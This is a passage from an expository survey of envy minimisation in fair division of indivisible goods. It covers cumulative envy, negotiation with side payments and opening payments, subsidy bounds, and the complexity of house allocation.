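Greco and Scarcello (2024), in *Maxileximin Envy Allocations and Connected Goods*, give the most envious agent absolute priority. They minimise the largest of the agents' worst envies, then the second largest among the allocations that tie, and so on. This is the leximin order, and for whole-number values, weights that fall steeply enough reproduce it. It ranks three agents with envies of 3 each above one agent with an envy of 4 and two with none, which is hard to accept for anyone who cares about total envy. If several allocations still tie, they choose one with the highest utilitarian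 welfare.

In another version of the problem, the goods are nodes of a network and each agent's bundle has to be connected. For example, the goods might be plots of land along a road, with each agent needing a single unbroken stretch. Finding the best allocation is complete for the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle. As with total envy, such an algorithm can use binary search, applied first to the largest envy, then to the next largest, and finally to the welfare.

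The problem is equally hard when the network is a simple path or a star, in which one central good is linked to all the others. It is no easier when an envy-free allocation is certain to exist, because the task is still to find the envy-free allocation with the highest welfare. Greco and Scarcello found a polynomial-time algorithm only for cases where the number of agents is fixed, the values are small, and the network is close to a tree.

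### Envy added up over time

All the objectives so far judge only the final allocation. Goldberg and colleagues consider goods that arrive one at a time, such as flats in a housing project that takes years to build. The planner knows the order and everybody's values in advance, but has to allocate each good permanently when it arrives. If $A^t$ is the allocation after $t$ goods, the maximum envy at that point is

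$$c_t = \max_{i,j}\; \max\big\{0,\; v_i(A_j^t) - v_i(A_i^t)\big\},$$

and the quantity to minimise is the cumulative maximum envy, $\sum_{t=1}^{m} c_t$. A large envy that lasts one round can count as much as a small envy that lasts for many.

The allocation with the least final envy can do very badly by this standard. In an example from the paper, two people with the same valuation share an even number of small goods worth 99 in total, followed by one good worth 100. Suppose there are 198 small goods worth 0.5 each. The smallest possible final envy is 1, which requires giving all the small goods to one person and the large one to the other. The second person then has nothing for 198 rounds, while the first person's lead grows to 99. The cumulative envy is 9,851.5.

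If the two people take turns with the small goods, the envy alternates between 0.5 and 0 until the last round, when it jumps to 100 because whoever gets the large good is ahead by its full value. The cumulative envy is $99 \times 0.5 + 100 = 149.5$, about 66 times less than under the first plan. Dividing the same 99 into smaller goods widens the gap, since the cumulative envy of the first plan grows with the number of rounds and that of the second does not change. Whether the second plan is better depends on what happens after the last good. If both people have to keep the final allocation for decades, an envy of 100 instead of 1 may matter more than the years of waiting.

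When valuations are identical, the cumulative envy can't be zero unless all the goods are worthless. Goldberg and colleagues show that it is always at least

$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\, v(\text{all goods}).$$

To see why, let $L_t$ be the value of the poorest agent's bundle after round $t$. The agent who receives the good $g_t$ had at least $L_{t-1}$ before, so she now has at least $L_{t-1} + v(g_t)$. The richest agent has at least this much too, and she has exactly $L_t + c_t$. Therefore

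$$v(g_t) \le c_t + (L_t - L_{t-1}).$$

The value of each new good is therefore at most the envy in that round plus the increase in the poorest agent's value. Adding this up over all rounds shows that the total value of the goods is at most the cumulative envy plus $L_m$, the poorest agent's final value. Since $L_m$ is at most $1/n$ of the total, the cumulative envy is at least $1 - 1/n$ of the total.

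This bound leads to an FPTAS for identical whole-number values and any fixed number of agents. The algorithm rounds each value down to a multiple of a small unit $\delta$ and finds the best plan for the rounded values by dynamic programming. After $t$ rounds nobody has more than $t$ goods, so rounding changes the envy by at most $t\delta$. Over the whole process, the errors can make the chosen plan worse than the best one by at most $\delta m(m+1)$. Setting

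$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon\,(1 - 1/n)\, v(\text{all goods})}{m(m+1)}$$

keeps this loss below a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. No such choice is possible for the final envy alone, because its minimum may be zero however valuable the goods are.

The argument also works for total envy summed over the rounds. Total envy is at least the maximum envy, so the same lower bound applies, and dividing $\delta$ by $n^2$ accounts for the larger number of pairs.

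Goldberg and colleagues prove that with many agents, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum envy within any constant factor unless P = NP, even if that minimum is positive and the agents have identical valuations. The same is true when agents' valuations differ but every good is valued at 0 or 1. Both proofs add worthless goods at the end, which can't change anybody's envy but each add a round in which any remaining envy counts again.

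For values of 0 and 1, the proof starts from the question of whether an envy-free allocation exists, which is NP-complete even in this case. It takes an instance with, say, 10 goods and adds 1,000 worthless ones. If the 10 goods have an envy-free allocation, the envy after $t$ goods is at most $t$ until the tenth good brings it to zero, so the cumulative envy is at most $1 + 2 + \dots + 9 = 45$. If they don't, the envy is at least 1 in the tenth round and every later round, so the cumulative envy is at least 1,001. Adding more worthless goods makes the gap arbitrarily large.

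The problem is much easier to approximate if the planner can also choose the order of the goods, as a food bank might with pallets in storage. For identical valuations, finding the best order and allocation is still NP-complete with two agents. But a greedy algorithm that allocates goods from least to most valuable, always giving the next one to whoever has the least, has an approximation factor of 3/2 for two agents and $n/(n-1)$ in general. For ten agents, its result is within about 11% of the minimum.

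Graham's algorithm does the opposite and places the large goods first, so that small ones are left to even out the final bundles. But when envy counts in every round, an early large good causes envy that lasts. In the example with 198 small goods, putting the good worth 100 first raises the lowest possible cumulative envy from at most 149.5 to 10,049.5.

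## Reducing envy by negotiation, 2007 to 2017

Chevaleyre and colleagues (2007) studied agents that care only about themselves, unlike the agents in the search methods of Netzer and colleagues, which cooperate to reduce envy. These self-interested agents trade goods for other goods or for money, and agree to a trade only if it makes them better off. No agent is in charge, which suits systems where none has the computing power, or the trust of the others, to decide for everyone. Chevaleyre and colleagues wanted to know whether such trading removes envy and, if not, how much remains.

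### Deals with side payments

Each good starts with an agent chosen at random. A deal can move any number of goods among any number of agents, and money can change hands at the same time. Write $p(i)$ for what agent $i$ pays in a deal, which is negative if she receives money. The payments in each deal add up to zero. If $\pi(i)$ is everything $i$ has paid so far minus everything she has received, her utility in allocation $A$ is

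$$u_i = v_i(A_i) - \pi(i).$$

Agents are short-sighted. They accept a deal that changes $A$ into $A'$ only if they gain from it immediately:

$$v_i(A'_i) - v_i(A_i) > p(i)$$

The agents never accept a temporary loss or wait for a better offer. An agent whose goods stay the same doesn't need to gain, but she never has to pay.

Payments that make a deal acceptable to everyone exist exactly when the deal raises utilitarian welfare. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006) give a short proof in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*. If everyone involved gains, adding up their gains cancels the payments and leaves $W(A') > W(A)$. Conversely, suppose a deal raises welfare by $S$. Let each agent pay the change in the value of her bundle minus $S/n$. The payments add up to $S - S = 0$, and everyone is better off by $S/n$.

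Trading therefore always ends at an allocation with the highest possible utilitarian welfare, which this literature calls efficient. Sandholm proved this in 1998. Every deal raises welfare, so no allocation can occur twice, and because there are finitely many allocations, trading must end. It can't end at an inefficient allocation, because moving straight to an efficient one would still be an acceptable deal.

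However, the deals may have to be complicated. Chevaleyre and colleagues give an example in their 2017 paper with three agents and four goods:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| $g_2$ | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| $g_3$ | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| $g_4$ | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| All four goods | 10 | 18 | 10 |

All other bundles are worth the sum of their goods. If agent 2 holds everything, welfare is 18, and giving two goods each to agents 1 and 3 would raise it to 20. But selling one good reduces the value of agent 2's bundle from 18 to 12, and nobody will pay more than 5 for it. No deal between two agents raises welfare, so all three have to agree to a single deal. Endriss and colleagues prove that almost any deal can be necessary in this way, however many agents and goods it involves. The only exceptions are deals that split into separate deals between different groups.

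Additive valuations avoid this problem. If an allocation is inefficient, somebody holds a good that another agent values more, so selling it is an acceptable deal. According to Endriss (2013), in *Distributed Fair Division*, no larger class of valuations guarantees that single-good deals are enough. With additive valuations, a good also moves only to someone who values it more, so it changes hands at most $n-1$ times, and there are at most $m(n-1)$ deals. In general, a badly chosen sequence of deals can pass through all $n^m$ allocations.

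### Two ways to split the gain

Usually many different prices would make a deal acceptable. Estivie, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2006), in *How Equitable is Rational Negotiation?*, proposed several rules for choosing among them, and two matter here. The locally uniform rule divides the gain in welfare $S$ equally among the agents taking part in the deal. If $d$ agents take part, each of them pays

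$$p(i) = v_i(A'_i) - v_i(A_i) - \frac{S}{d},$$

and the others pay nothing. The globally uniform rule divides the gain among all $n$ agents, so everyone pays

$$p(i) = v_i(A'_i) - v_i(A_i) - \frac{S}{n}.$$

Suppose Fay owns a bicycle. She values it at 4, Gus values it at 7, and Hal has no use for it. If Gus buys it, welfare rises by 3. Under the local rule, he pays Fay 5.50, and each of them gains 1.50. Under the global rule, he pays 6, of which Fay receives 5 and Hal receives 1, so each of the three gains 1.

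The local rule more realistically predicts what two self-interested traders would agree on. Estivie and colleagues point out that its equal split maximises the product of the traders' gains and matches the outcome of a well-known bargaining strategy. The global rule effectively taxes trade for the benefit of bystanders. The traders can work out the payments from their own valuations and the number of agents, without knowing what anyone else wants.

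### A fair price that nobody would accept

Here, an agent envies another if she would prefer the other's goods and payments to her own. With Hal left out, suppose Gus buys the bicycle from Fay at price $x$. Fay values it at 4 and Gus at 7, so she accepts only if $x$ is more than 4, and he accepts only if $x$ is less than 7. After the sale, Gus has a utility of $7 - x$ and would have $x$ in Fay's position, so he envies her unless $x \le 3.5$. Fay has $x$ and would have $4 - x$ in his position, so she envies him unless $x \ge 2$. An envy-free price must therefore be between 2 and 3.5, but Fay would accept none of these prices. This example, from Chevaleyre and colleagues, shows that voluntary trade can't always eliminate envy, even with two agents and one good.

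Trade can still reduce envy. Before the sale, Gus envies Fay by 7. At a price of 5.50 his envy falls to 4, and at a price just above 4 it falls to just above 1.

### The opening payment

To get around this conflict, Chevaleyre and colleagues add a compulsory payment before trading begins. Given the initial allocation $A^0$, each agent pays

$$\pi_0(i) = v_i(A^0_i) - \frac{W(A^0)}{n}.$$

Each agent pays in the full value of what she holds and gets back an equal share of the total. This leaves all agents with the same utility, although they may still envy one another.

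Their theorem also requires valuations to be supermodular, which means that for any bundles $S$ and $T$,

$$v(S \cup T) \ge v(S) + v(T) - v(S \cap T).$$

Under a supermodular valuation, goods may be worth more together than apart, like a left and a right shoe, but never less. Additive valuations are supermodular because the two sides of the defining inequality are always equal. A valuation is not supermodular if a second piano adds nothing to the value of the first.

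If valuations are supermodular, everyone makes the opening payment, and all deals use the globally uniform rule, then every sequence of acceptable deals ends in a state that is both efficient and envy-free. The proof takes five steps:

1. After the opening payment, $\pi(i) = v_i(A_i) - W(A)/n$ for every agent, so each has a utility of $W(A)/n$.
2. Deals preserve this equation. The global rule adds the change in $v_i(A_i)$ to $\pi(i)$ and subtracts the change in $W(A)/n$, so the equation still holds for the new allocation.
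3. Trading ends at an efficient allocation $A^*$, as it does under any payment rule.
4. Take any two agents $i$ and $j$. Since $A^*$ is efficient, giving both their bundles to $i$ can't raise welfare, so $v_i(A^*_i) + v_j(A^*_j) \ge v_i(A^*_i \cup A^*_j)$. Supermodularity makes the right-hand side at least $v_i(A^*_i) + v_i(A^*_j)$. Therefore $v_j(A^*_j) \ge v_i(A^*_j)$, which means that $j$ values her own bundle at least as much as $i$ values it.
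5. In $j$'s position, $i$ would have a utility of $v_i(A^*_j) - \pi(j) = v_i(A^*_j) - v_j(A^*_j) + W(A^*)/n$. By step 4 this is at most $W(A^*)/n$, which is what she already has.

Anyone who wants another agent's bundle would also have to take on the owner's payments, which reflect the owner's higher valuation of it.

Suppose that agent 1 in the table starts with $g_4$, agent 2 with $g_2$ and $g_3$, and agent 3 with $g_1$. Only agent 2 values what she holds, at 8. In the opening payment, she pays 16/3 and the others receive 8/3 each, which leaves everyone with a utility of 8/3. A single deal then gives $g_1$ and $g_2$ to agent 1 and $g_3$ and $g_4$ to agent 3. Welfare rises from 8 to 20, and everyone's utility rises to 20/3. Agent 2 ends with no goods and 20/3 in money.

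Other sensible payments can leave some agents envious. In the 1940s Knaster devised a procedure that guarantees each of $n$ agents at least $1/n$ of what she thinks all the goods are worth. In this example, its payments would give agent 2 a total of 76/9 in money, while agents 1 and 3 would each have a utility of 52/9. Every agent would receive her guaranteed share, but agent 1 would envy agent 2's money.

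Both conditions of the theorem are hard to relax. Suppose Ida values either of two pianos at 6 but gains nothing from a second, while Jon's valuation is additive, with the first piano worth 3 and the second 4. The efficient allocation gives Ida the first piano and Jon the second, for a total value of 10. The scheme equalises their utilities at 5 by having Ida pay Jon 1. Ida then values Jon's piano and the payment at 7, so she envies him by 2. Without the payment there would have been no envy. Chevaleyre and colleagues prove that the scheme can fail in this way for every class of valuations that includes all the supermodular ones and at least one other. They also prove that no other scheme works for all supermodular valuations if the payments in a deal may depend only on how much the deal changes each agent's value.

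### Who would agree to the opening payment?

The obvious objection is that the opening payment isn't voluntary, since Fay has to give Gus 2 before trading starts. Gus then buys the bicycle for 5.50, so his net payment is 3.50, and both end up with a utility of 3.50. But Fay started with a bicycle worth 4 to her, so she would have been better off refusing to take part.

This is unavoidable under the scheme, because the opening payment removes any advantage from starting with valuable goods, and everyone finishes with the same utility, $W(A^*)/n$. In their 2017 paper, Chevaleyre and colleagues say that because the initial allocation is random, nobody can derive any rights from it. That seems a good answer for flatmates dividing what a previous tenant left behind, but not for people trading their own possessions. When nobody values what she initially holds, the opening payments are all zero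 and the objection does not apply.

The theorem also assumes that everyone tells the truth. If Gus claimed to value the bicycle at only 5, his net payment would be 2.50 and his true utility would rise from 3.50 to 4.50. Another payment formula wouldn't solve this. *Fair Allocation of Improvements* (Klein Elmalem, Gonen and Segal-Halevi, 2026) cites the known result that, when each agent gets one item, no deterministic procedure with balanced payments can be both truthful and even weakly fair.

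### Trading on a network

In a large population, people trade mostly with those they know, and they can hardly envy someone whose possessions they have never seen. Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet (2007) therefore put the agents on a network in *Allocating Goods on a Graph to Eliminate Envy*. All the agents in a deal must be directly connected to one another, and agents envy only those they are directly connected to.

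The convergence theorem still holds. With supermodular valuations, the opening payment and the global rule, trading ends in an allocation where no agent envies anyone she can see. Step 4 of the proof needs only that giving both bundles to one of two connected agents can't raise welfare. If it could, they would still have an acceptable deal.

Because of the network, negotiation can end in an inefficient allocation. Suppose three agents stand in a line and value a single good at 1, 0 and 100. The agent who values it at 1 holds it. The agent in the middle won't buy it, and the agent who values it at 100 can't trade with the holder. The opening payment gives each agent a utility of 1/3, and no trade follows. Nobody envies a neighbour, but if the agents at the two ends could see each other, the one who values the good at 100 would envy the holder by 99. The absence of visible envy may therefore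 be a poor guide to how well the goods are allocated.

Payments must also go to some agents who are not connected to everyone in the deal. Suppose the third agent in a line wants none of the goods, and nobody has paid anything yet. If the first agent pays the second for something, the third will envy the second's money unless the third is also paid. A rule that pays only the traders and the agents connected to all of them cannot prevent this envy, but the global rule does.

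### Trading without the opening payment

Chevaleyre and colleagues used simulations to see how much envy remains if every payment is voluntary. Each run in the 2007 experiments had 20 agents and between 50 and 500 goods. Valuations were additive, and every agent valued 50 randomly chosen goods at whole numbers drawn uniformly from 1 to 100 and the rest at zero. Each run started from a random allocation, and then agents in random order went through their goods, looking for a buyer. Trading continued until no acceptable single-good deal was left, so the final allocation was always efficient.

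In one run with 150 goods, the local payment rule and no opening payments, trading ended after about 320 deals with total envy close to zero. Envy didn't fall at every step, but it did fall on average over many runs. Under the global rule, again without opening payments, trading converged slightly faster and ended with less envy.

The setbacks come from agents outside the deal. With additive valuations, a deal between two agents always reduces any envy between them. If Gus gains 1.50 from buying the bicycle, he also values Fay's position at 1.50 less, because she gives up what he gains. The gap closes by twice his gain, which is why his envy fell from 7 to 4. But a third person who wants a bicycle may now envy Gus more. Endriss and colleagues conclude that agents can't tell whether a deal reduces overall envy if they know only the valuations of those taking part.

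On average, 19 of the 20 agents were envious at the start, regardless of the number of goods, because the initial allocation ignored their preferences. The number of agents who were envious after trading fell steeply as the number of goods increased, and was close to zero when there were many goods.

This result depends heavily on how the experiment generated the valuations. Each agent always wanted 50 goods, so adding goods also reduced competition:

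| Goods | Average goods per agent | Average number of agents who want each good |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 150 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| 500 | 25 | 2 |

With 50 goods, every agent wants every good, and an agent who wins two may well envy someone who wins five. With 500 goods, a rough calculation suggests that each agent ends up with about 22 of the 50 goods she wants. The other 28 are spread over 19 agents, so she wants only one or two of the goods each of them holds. Her own bundle is worth over 1,000 to her and another agent's is worth less than 100 on average, so she would envy another agent only if their payments differed by a very large amount.

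Chevaleyre and colleagues acknowledged that the uniform distribution partly explains their results. Estivie and colleagues had already noticed that uniformly random preferences seldom bring agents into conflict, so for valuations that are not additive they switched to a generator designed to imitate realistic auction bids. They measured the poorest agent's utility rather than envy, but the results suggest that the local rule can leave some agents badly off. With 15 goods, going from two agents to three reduced average utility by a third and the poorest agent's utility by 65%. The two rules are the same with two agents, but with three, every two-person deal excludes one agent.

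More recent theory also suggests caution about the trend. Wu (2026), in *Asymptotic Subsidies for Envy-Free Allocation*, considers large populations of agents with random additive values for the goods. If the goods divide evenly among the agents, with at least two each, an envy-free allocation very probably exists without payments. If they don't divide evenly, removing the envy can take a lot of money, so a few extra goods can make envy harder to avoid. With 1,000 agents and 2,300 goods, each worth at most 1, removing the envy takes about 700 units of outside money.

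### Finding a deal that also reduces envy

Agents who reject the opening payment could instead look for deals that everyone involved accepts and that also reduce envy. In 2017 Chevaleyre and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a deal exists is NP-complete when the agents are on a network. The result holds for total envy and for any other degree of envy that can be computed from the envy matrix in polynomial time and is zero exactly when nobody envies anybody, a property called discernibility. It holds even if all agents are single-minded, which means that each wants one particular bundle and values any bundle that doesn't contain it at zero.

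The problem is in NP because a proposed deal and its payments are easy to check. The proof that it is NP-hard is a reduction from Clique, the problem of deciding whether a network has $K$ members who are all connected to one another, like the 300 mutual friends in Fortnow's example. Each of the network's $n$ members becomes a buyer with the same connections. There is one good for each buyer, which she values at 1. An auctioneer, connected to every buyer, holds all $n$ goods and values the complete set at $K-1$ and any smaller set at zero.

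Each buyer also has $K - \varepsilon$ in money from earlier trades, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The proof accounts for this money by adding, for each buyer, a partner who bought something from her earlier and is content with it. At the start, the auctioneer envies every buyer by $1 - \varepsilon$, and nobody else is envious.

The auctioneer loses $K-1$ by giving up even one good, so an acceptable deal has to create more than $K-1$ in new value. Each buyer can contribute at most 1, so at least $K$ buyers have to take part, and they must all be connected. If the network has no such group, no acceptable deal exists.

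If it does have one, we can enlarge the group until no other buyer is connected to all its members. Each member buys the good she wants, and together they pay $K - \varepsilon$, which is more than the auctioneer loses and costs each member less than 1. For every buyer outside the group, some member isn't connected to her. That member takes the good the outsider wants, so the outsider can't see it. The auctioneer now has as much money as any buyer, and nobody can see anything to envy.

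For example, suppose four buyers want one good each and $K = 3$. Buyers 1, 2 and 3 are all connected to each other, and buyer 4 is connected only to buyer 3. The auctioneer values the full set at 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each buyer has 2.50 in money. Buyers 1, 2 and 3 pay about 0.83 each for goods worth 1 to them, and buyer 1 also takes buyer 4's good. The auctioneer had envied each of the four buyers by 0.50, so total envy falls from 2 to zero. If buyers 1 and 2 were not connected, at most two buyers could trade together. They could create at most 2 in new value, which would only match the auctioneer's loss, so there would be no deal.

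The proof assumes only that the measure of envy is discernible. In these instances, whenever an acceptable deal exists, some acceptable deal removes all envy, which brings any discernible measure to zero.

Finding any acceptable deal, whether or not it reduces envy, is also NP-complete for several common ways of describing valuations. Requiring the deal to reduce envy therefore doesn't make the problem harder in this sense. Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet found this surprising, since two conditions seem harder to satisfy than one. The envy condition adds only one quick calculation to the check of a proposed deal, so the problem stays in NP. Finding a group of agents and a set of goods that raise welfare is already the hard part.

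The theorem doesn't cover additive valuations. With these, an acceptable deal is easy to find by checking whether any agent holds a good that someone she is connected to values more than she does.

### When only money can move

Much of the difficulty comes from moving the goods. If the allocation is fixed, finding the best payments is easy. According to *Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Goods and Chores* (2026), economists have studied money as a remedy for envy since at least the 1980s, when Svensson and Maskin wrote about it. *Towards Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Envy-freeable Allocations* (2023) gives the basic condition, due to Halpern and Shah: payments can remove all envy from an allocation exactly when no reshuffling of the existing bundles among the agents would raise utilitarian welfare. Every efficient allocation meets this condition, even when valuations are not supermodular, as in the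 example with the pianos.

Many papers now assume that the money comes from outside as a subsidy, so nobody has to pay. If Gus has the bicycle, a subsidy of 4 to Fay is enough to end her envy. Taking 2 from each of them afterwards doesn't change how their shares compare, and the result is the same as Gus paying Fay 2, the lowest envy-free price. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022), a survey, notes that the smallest subsidy for a given allocation can be computed in polynomial time. Finding the smallest subsidy over all allocations is NP-hard, because that subsidy is zero exactly when an envy-free allocation exists. *The Complexity of Minimizing Subsidies in Envy-Free House Allocation* (2026) studies this minimum when each person receives one house.

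Brustle and co-authors proved in 2020 that one unit of money per agent is always enough to eliminate envy when valuations are additive and no good is worth more than 1 to anyone. For valuations in which an extra good never hurts, they bounded the subsidy by $2(n-1)^2$. Dupré la Tour (2026), in *Subquadratic Subsidies for Nonnegative or Nonpositive Valuations*, reduced this to the order of $n^{3/2}\sqrt{\log n}$, assuming that adding one good changes a bundle's value by at most 1.

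When payments can't remove all envy, Klein Elmalem and colleagues show how to minimise the maximum envy for a fixed assignment. They study building projects in which owners exchange old flats for new ones and compare how much each has gained. If two owners receive identical new flats and each thinks her own old flat was better, each believes she has gained less than the other, and no payment can satisfy both.

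Their method uses the signed differences that Feldman and Kirman's cut-off discards. An arrow runs from each agent to every other, labelled with the amount by which she prefers the other's position, which is negative if she prefers her own. Giving an agent money lowers the labels on all arrows leaving her and raises those on all arrows pointing to her by the same amount, so payments never change the total around a cycle of arrows. At least one label in a cycle is always as high as the cycle's average, so the highest cycle average is a lower bound on maximum envy, provided it isn't negative.

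Payments can always reach this bound. Subtracting the highest average from every label leaves no cycle with a positive total. Halpern and Shah's method then gives payments that remove all the remaining envy, and with these payments nobody envies anyone by more than the subtracted amount under the original labels. The whole computation takes polynomial time.

If Fay keeps the bicycle, for example, her arrow to Gus is labelled −4 and his arrow to her is labelled 7. The total is 3 and the average 1.50. When Fay pays Gus 2.75, both labels become 1.50, and no other payment gives a lower maximum. If one flat owner thinks her old flat was worth 30,000 more than her neighbour's, and the neighbour thinks his was worth 10,000 more than hers, the maximum envy can't fall below 20,000. It reaches that level when the neighbour pays her 5,000.

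Total envy can't fall below the total around any cycle either, which is 3 if Fay keeps the bicycle. For a fixed allocation, the payments that minimise total envy can also be found in polynomial time, because the problem is a linear program.

Klein Elmalem and colleagues don't know whether a polynomial-time algorithm can choose both the assignment of new flats and the payments. In simulations based on a survey of 45 homeowners, they assigned the flats to maximise welfare and then chose the payments that minimised maximum envy. The remaining envy could be around 20% of the value of a flat.

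## One house each: existence is easy, minimising is not, 2019 to 2026

For additive valuations, a fast algorithm for deciding whether an envy-free allocation exists would also give a fast algorithm for finding the minimum envy. When every agent must receive exactly one good, deciding existence is easy but minimising envy is not. Researchers call this case house allocation, although the goods can also be offices, dormitory rooms or places on a course. There are $n$ agents and $m \ge n$ houses, and some houses may stay empty.

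The choice of which houses to leave empty can greatly affect envy. Suppose Kim and Lou both value three houses at 5, 3 and 3. If one of them gets the best house, the other is envious by 2. If the best house stays empty, each gets a house worth 3 and there is no envy.

Madathil and colleagues point out that EF1, the usual weaker test of fairness, is no help in this setting. No bundle has more than one good, so every allocation passes. Comparing allocations that are not envy-free therefore requires measuring the envy.

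### Emptying the houses that too many agents want

When there are exactly as many houses as agents, every house has an occupant, so an agent is free of envy only if she gets one of her favourites. An envy-free allocation exists if each agent can get a different favourite, which standard matching algorithms can check quickly. Usually no such allocation exists. If 10 agents rank 10 houses at random, the chance that they all have different favourites is about 1 in 2,756.

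With spare houses, favourites are not the whole story, as Kim and Lou show. Gan, Suksompong and Voudouris (2019), in *Envy-Freeness in House Allocation Problems*, found a polynomial-time algorithm for this case. It repeats the following steps:

1. Link each agent to her favourites among the remaining houses.
2. If every agent can have a different favourite, return that allocation, which is envy-free.
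3. Otherwise, some group of agents outnumbers the houses that its members are linked to. Find such a group that contains no smaller one, and delete all the houses linked to it.
4. If fewer houses than agents remain, report that no envy-free allocation exists.

Kim and Lou are both linked to the house worth 5, so the algorithm deletes it. In the next round both are linked to the other two houses, and each can have one.

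The group in step 3 must not contain a smaller overcrowded group. Gan and colleagues give an example with four houses. Agent 1 ranks house 1 first, then houses 3 and 4 equally, then house 2. Agent 2 ranks the houses in the order 1, 4, 2, 3. Agent 3 ranks house 2 first, then house 1, then houses 3 and 4 equally. Agents 1 and 2 both rank house 1 first, so the algorithm deletes it. Agent 1 can then have house 3, agent 2 house 4 and agent 3 house 2, with no envy.

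All three agents together were also overcrowded in the first round, since they had only two favourite houses between them. Deleting both houses would have left two houses for three agents, and the algorithm would have missed the solution. If agent 1 instead preferred house 4 to house 3, agents 1 and 2 would compete again in the second round. Deleting house 4 would then leave too few houses, so no envy-free allocation would exist.

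Deleting the houses is safe because no envy-free allocation can use any of them. An overcrowded group that contains no smaller one has $k+1$ agents and $k$ houses, for some $k$. Suppose an envy-free allocation used $y \ge 1$ of these houses. At most $k-y$ members of the group can have all their favourites among the $k-y$ unused houses, because any more would form a smaller overcrowded group. So at least $y+1$ members have a favourite among the $y$ houses in use. Each of them needs one of those houses to avoid envy, but there are only $y$.

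Every round deletes at least one house, so there are at most $m$ rounds. Gan and colleagues also show that with random rankings and many agents, an envy-free allocation very probably exists once there are more than about $2.72\,n \ln n$ houses, or about 1,250 for 100 agents. With that many houses, there is probably one for each agent that only she values very highly.

An envy-free allocation can be wasteful. Moving Kim into the empty house worth 5 would make Kim better off without changing Lou's house, but Lou would then envy Kim.

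### The number of envious agents

Gan and colleagues' algorithm efficiently recognises when the minimum envy is zero, so minimising envy can't be proved hard here as it was in earlier sections, by showing that recognising zero is hard. Kamiyama, Manurangsi and Suksompong (2021) gave the first separate proof of hardness in *On the Complexity of Fair House Allocation*. They showed that deciding whether an allocation can leave at least a given number of agents free of envy is NP-complete, even if every agent values every house at 0 or 1.

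A later proof by Madathil and colleagues is easier to follow. It is another reduction from Clique, the search for $k$ members of a network who are all connected. Given a network, it creates these agents and houses:

- There is one agent for each member and one for each connection.
- There is one house for each connection. It is worth 1 to the connection's own agent and to the agents of the two members it joins, and 0 to everyone else.
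- There are also houses that nobody wants. Their number is the total number of agents minus $k(k-1)/2$.

There are too few unwanted houses, so at least $k(k-1)/2$ agents must receive connection houses. We can assume that each occupied connection house goes to its own connection agent, because if someone else has it, the connection agent is envious, and swapping the two agents' houses satisfies her while making at most one other agent envious.

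All the member agents then live in unwanted houses. A member agent is envious if the house for any of her connections is occupied, and nobody else is envious. The number of envious agents is therefore lowest when the occupied houses belong to connections that touch as few members as possible. Any $k(k-1)/2$ connections touch at least $k$ members, and exactly $k$ only if those members are all connected to one another. So an allocation with at most $k$ envious agents exists exactly when the network has the required group.

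For example, suppose members 1, 2 and 3 are all connected to each other, member 4 is connected only to member 3, and $k = 3$. There are eight agents, four connection houses and five unwanted houses, so at least three agents must live in connection houses. If the occupied connection houses are the three for the connections among members 1, 2 and 3, only those members' agents are envious. If the four connections formed a square instead, any three of them would involve all four members, so at least four agents would be envious.

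At most three agents want any given house in this construction. Madathil and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where at most two agents want each house. Their reduction also shows that the problem is W[1]-hard when parameterised by the number of envious agents allowed.

Kamiyama and colleagues also showed that it is hard to approximate the largest possible number of envy-*free* agents, as distinct from the smallest possible number of envious ones. For any constant $\gamma > 0$, no polynomial-time algorithm gets within a factor of $n^{1-\gamma}$ of this maximum, assuming P is not NP and the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is an unproved conjecture about the difficulty of finding small, isolated groups in a network. Giving a single agent her favourite house always gets within a factor of $n$, so under these assumptions polynomial-time algorithms can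 hardly improve on this trivial method.

The proof starts from a network with a left side and a right side, and the problem of finding two equally large groups, one on each side, that are fully linked, meaning every member of one is linked to every member of the other. Left members become agents and right members become numbered houses. An agent likes all the houses she is linked to equally. She prefers any house she is not linked to, and the higher its number, the more she prefers it. There are also poor houses, which all agents rank last and in the same order. If two or more agents are free of envy, none of them can have a poor house. The half with the lower-numbered houses must be linked to every house held by the other half, or they would envy the occupants. So if many agents are envy-free, the network contains two fully linked groups, each half as large as the set of envy-free agents.

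No similar result follows for the number of envious agents. Suppose the best allocation for 1,000 agents leaves 10 of them free of envy, and an algorithm finds one that leaves only 1 free of envy. The algorithm is off by a factor of 10 in the number of envy-free agents, but its 999 envious agents are less than 1% above the minimum of 990. Hosseini, Roy and Sethia (2025), in *Fair Societies*, nevertheless quote the factor as a result about minimising the number of envious agents.

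### The most agents that anyone envies

Madathil and colleagues also measure envy by the largest number of other agents that any one agent envies. Gan and colleagues' algorithm decides whether this number can be zero, but deciding whether it can be at most one is NP-complete, even if each agent wants at most two houses.

The proof uses Independent Set, the problem of deciding whether a network has $k$ members with no connections among them. Each member has a house and an agent who wants only that house. Each connection has three agents, who want the houses of both members it joins. There are also unwanted houses, $k$ fewer than the number of agents, so at least $k$ agents must get member houses.

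If two of the occupied houses belong to connected members, three agents want both houses. At least one of the three lives in neither and envies both occupants. If no two occupied houses belong to connected members, each house can go to its own member's agent, and nobody envies more than one person. So an allocation in which nobody envies more than one person exists exactly when the network has $k$ members, no two of whom are connected.

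This measure counts people, so it differs from maximum envy. When all values are 0 or 1, maximum envy is either 0 or 1, and Gan and colleagues' algorithm is enough to minimise it.

Madathil and colleagues' third measure is total envy counted in pairs. They give an example with four agents in which two allocations tie on this measure but differ on the other two:

| Agent | Ranking of the houses | First allocation | People she envies | Second allocation | People she envies |
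|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | $h_1$ | 0 | $h_1$ | 0 |
| $b$ | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | $h_4$ | 3 | $h_2$ | 1 |
| $c$ | $h_2, h_3, h_4, h_1$ | $h_2$ | 0 | $h_3$ | 1 |
| $d$ | $h_3, h_4, h_1, h_2$ | $h_3$ | 0 | $h_4$ | 1 |

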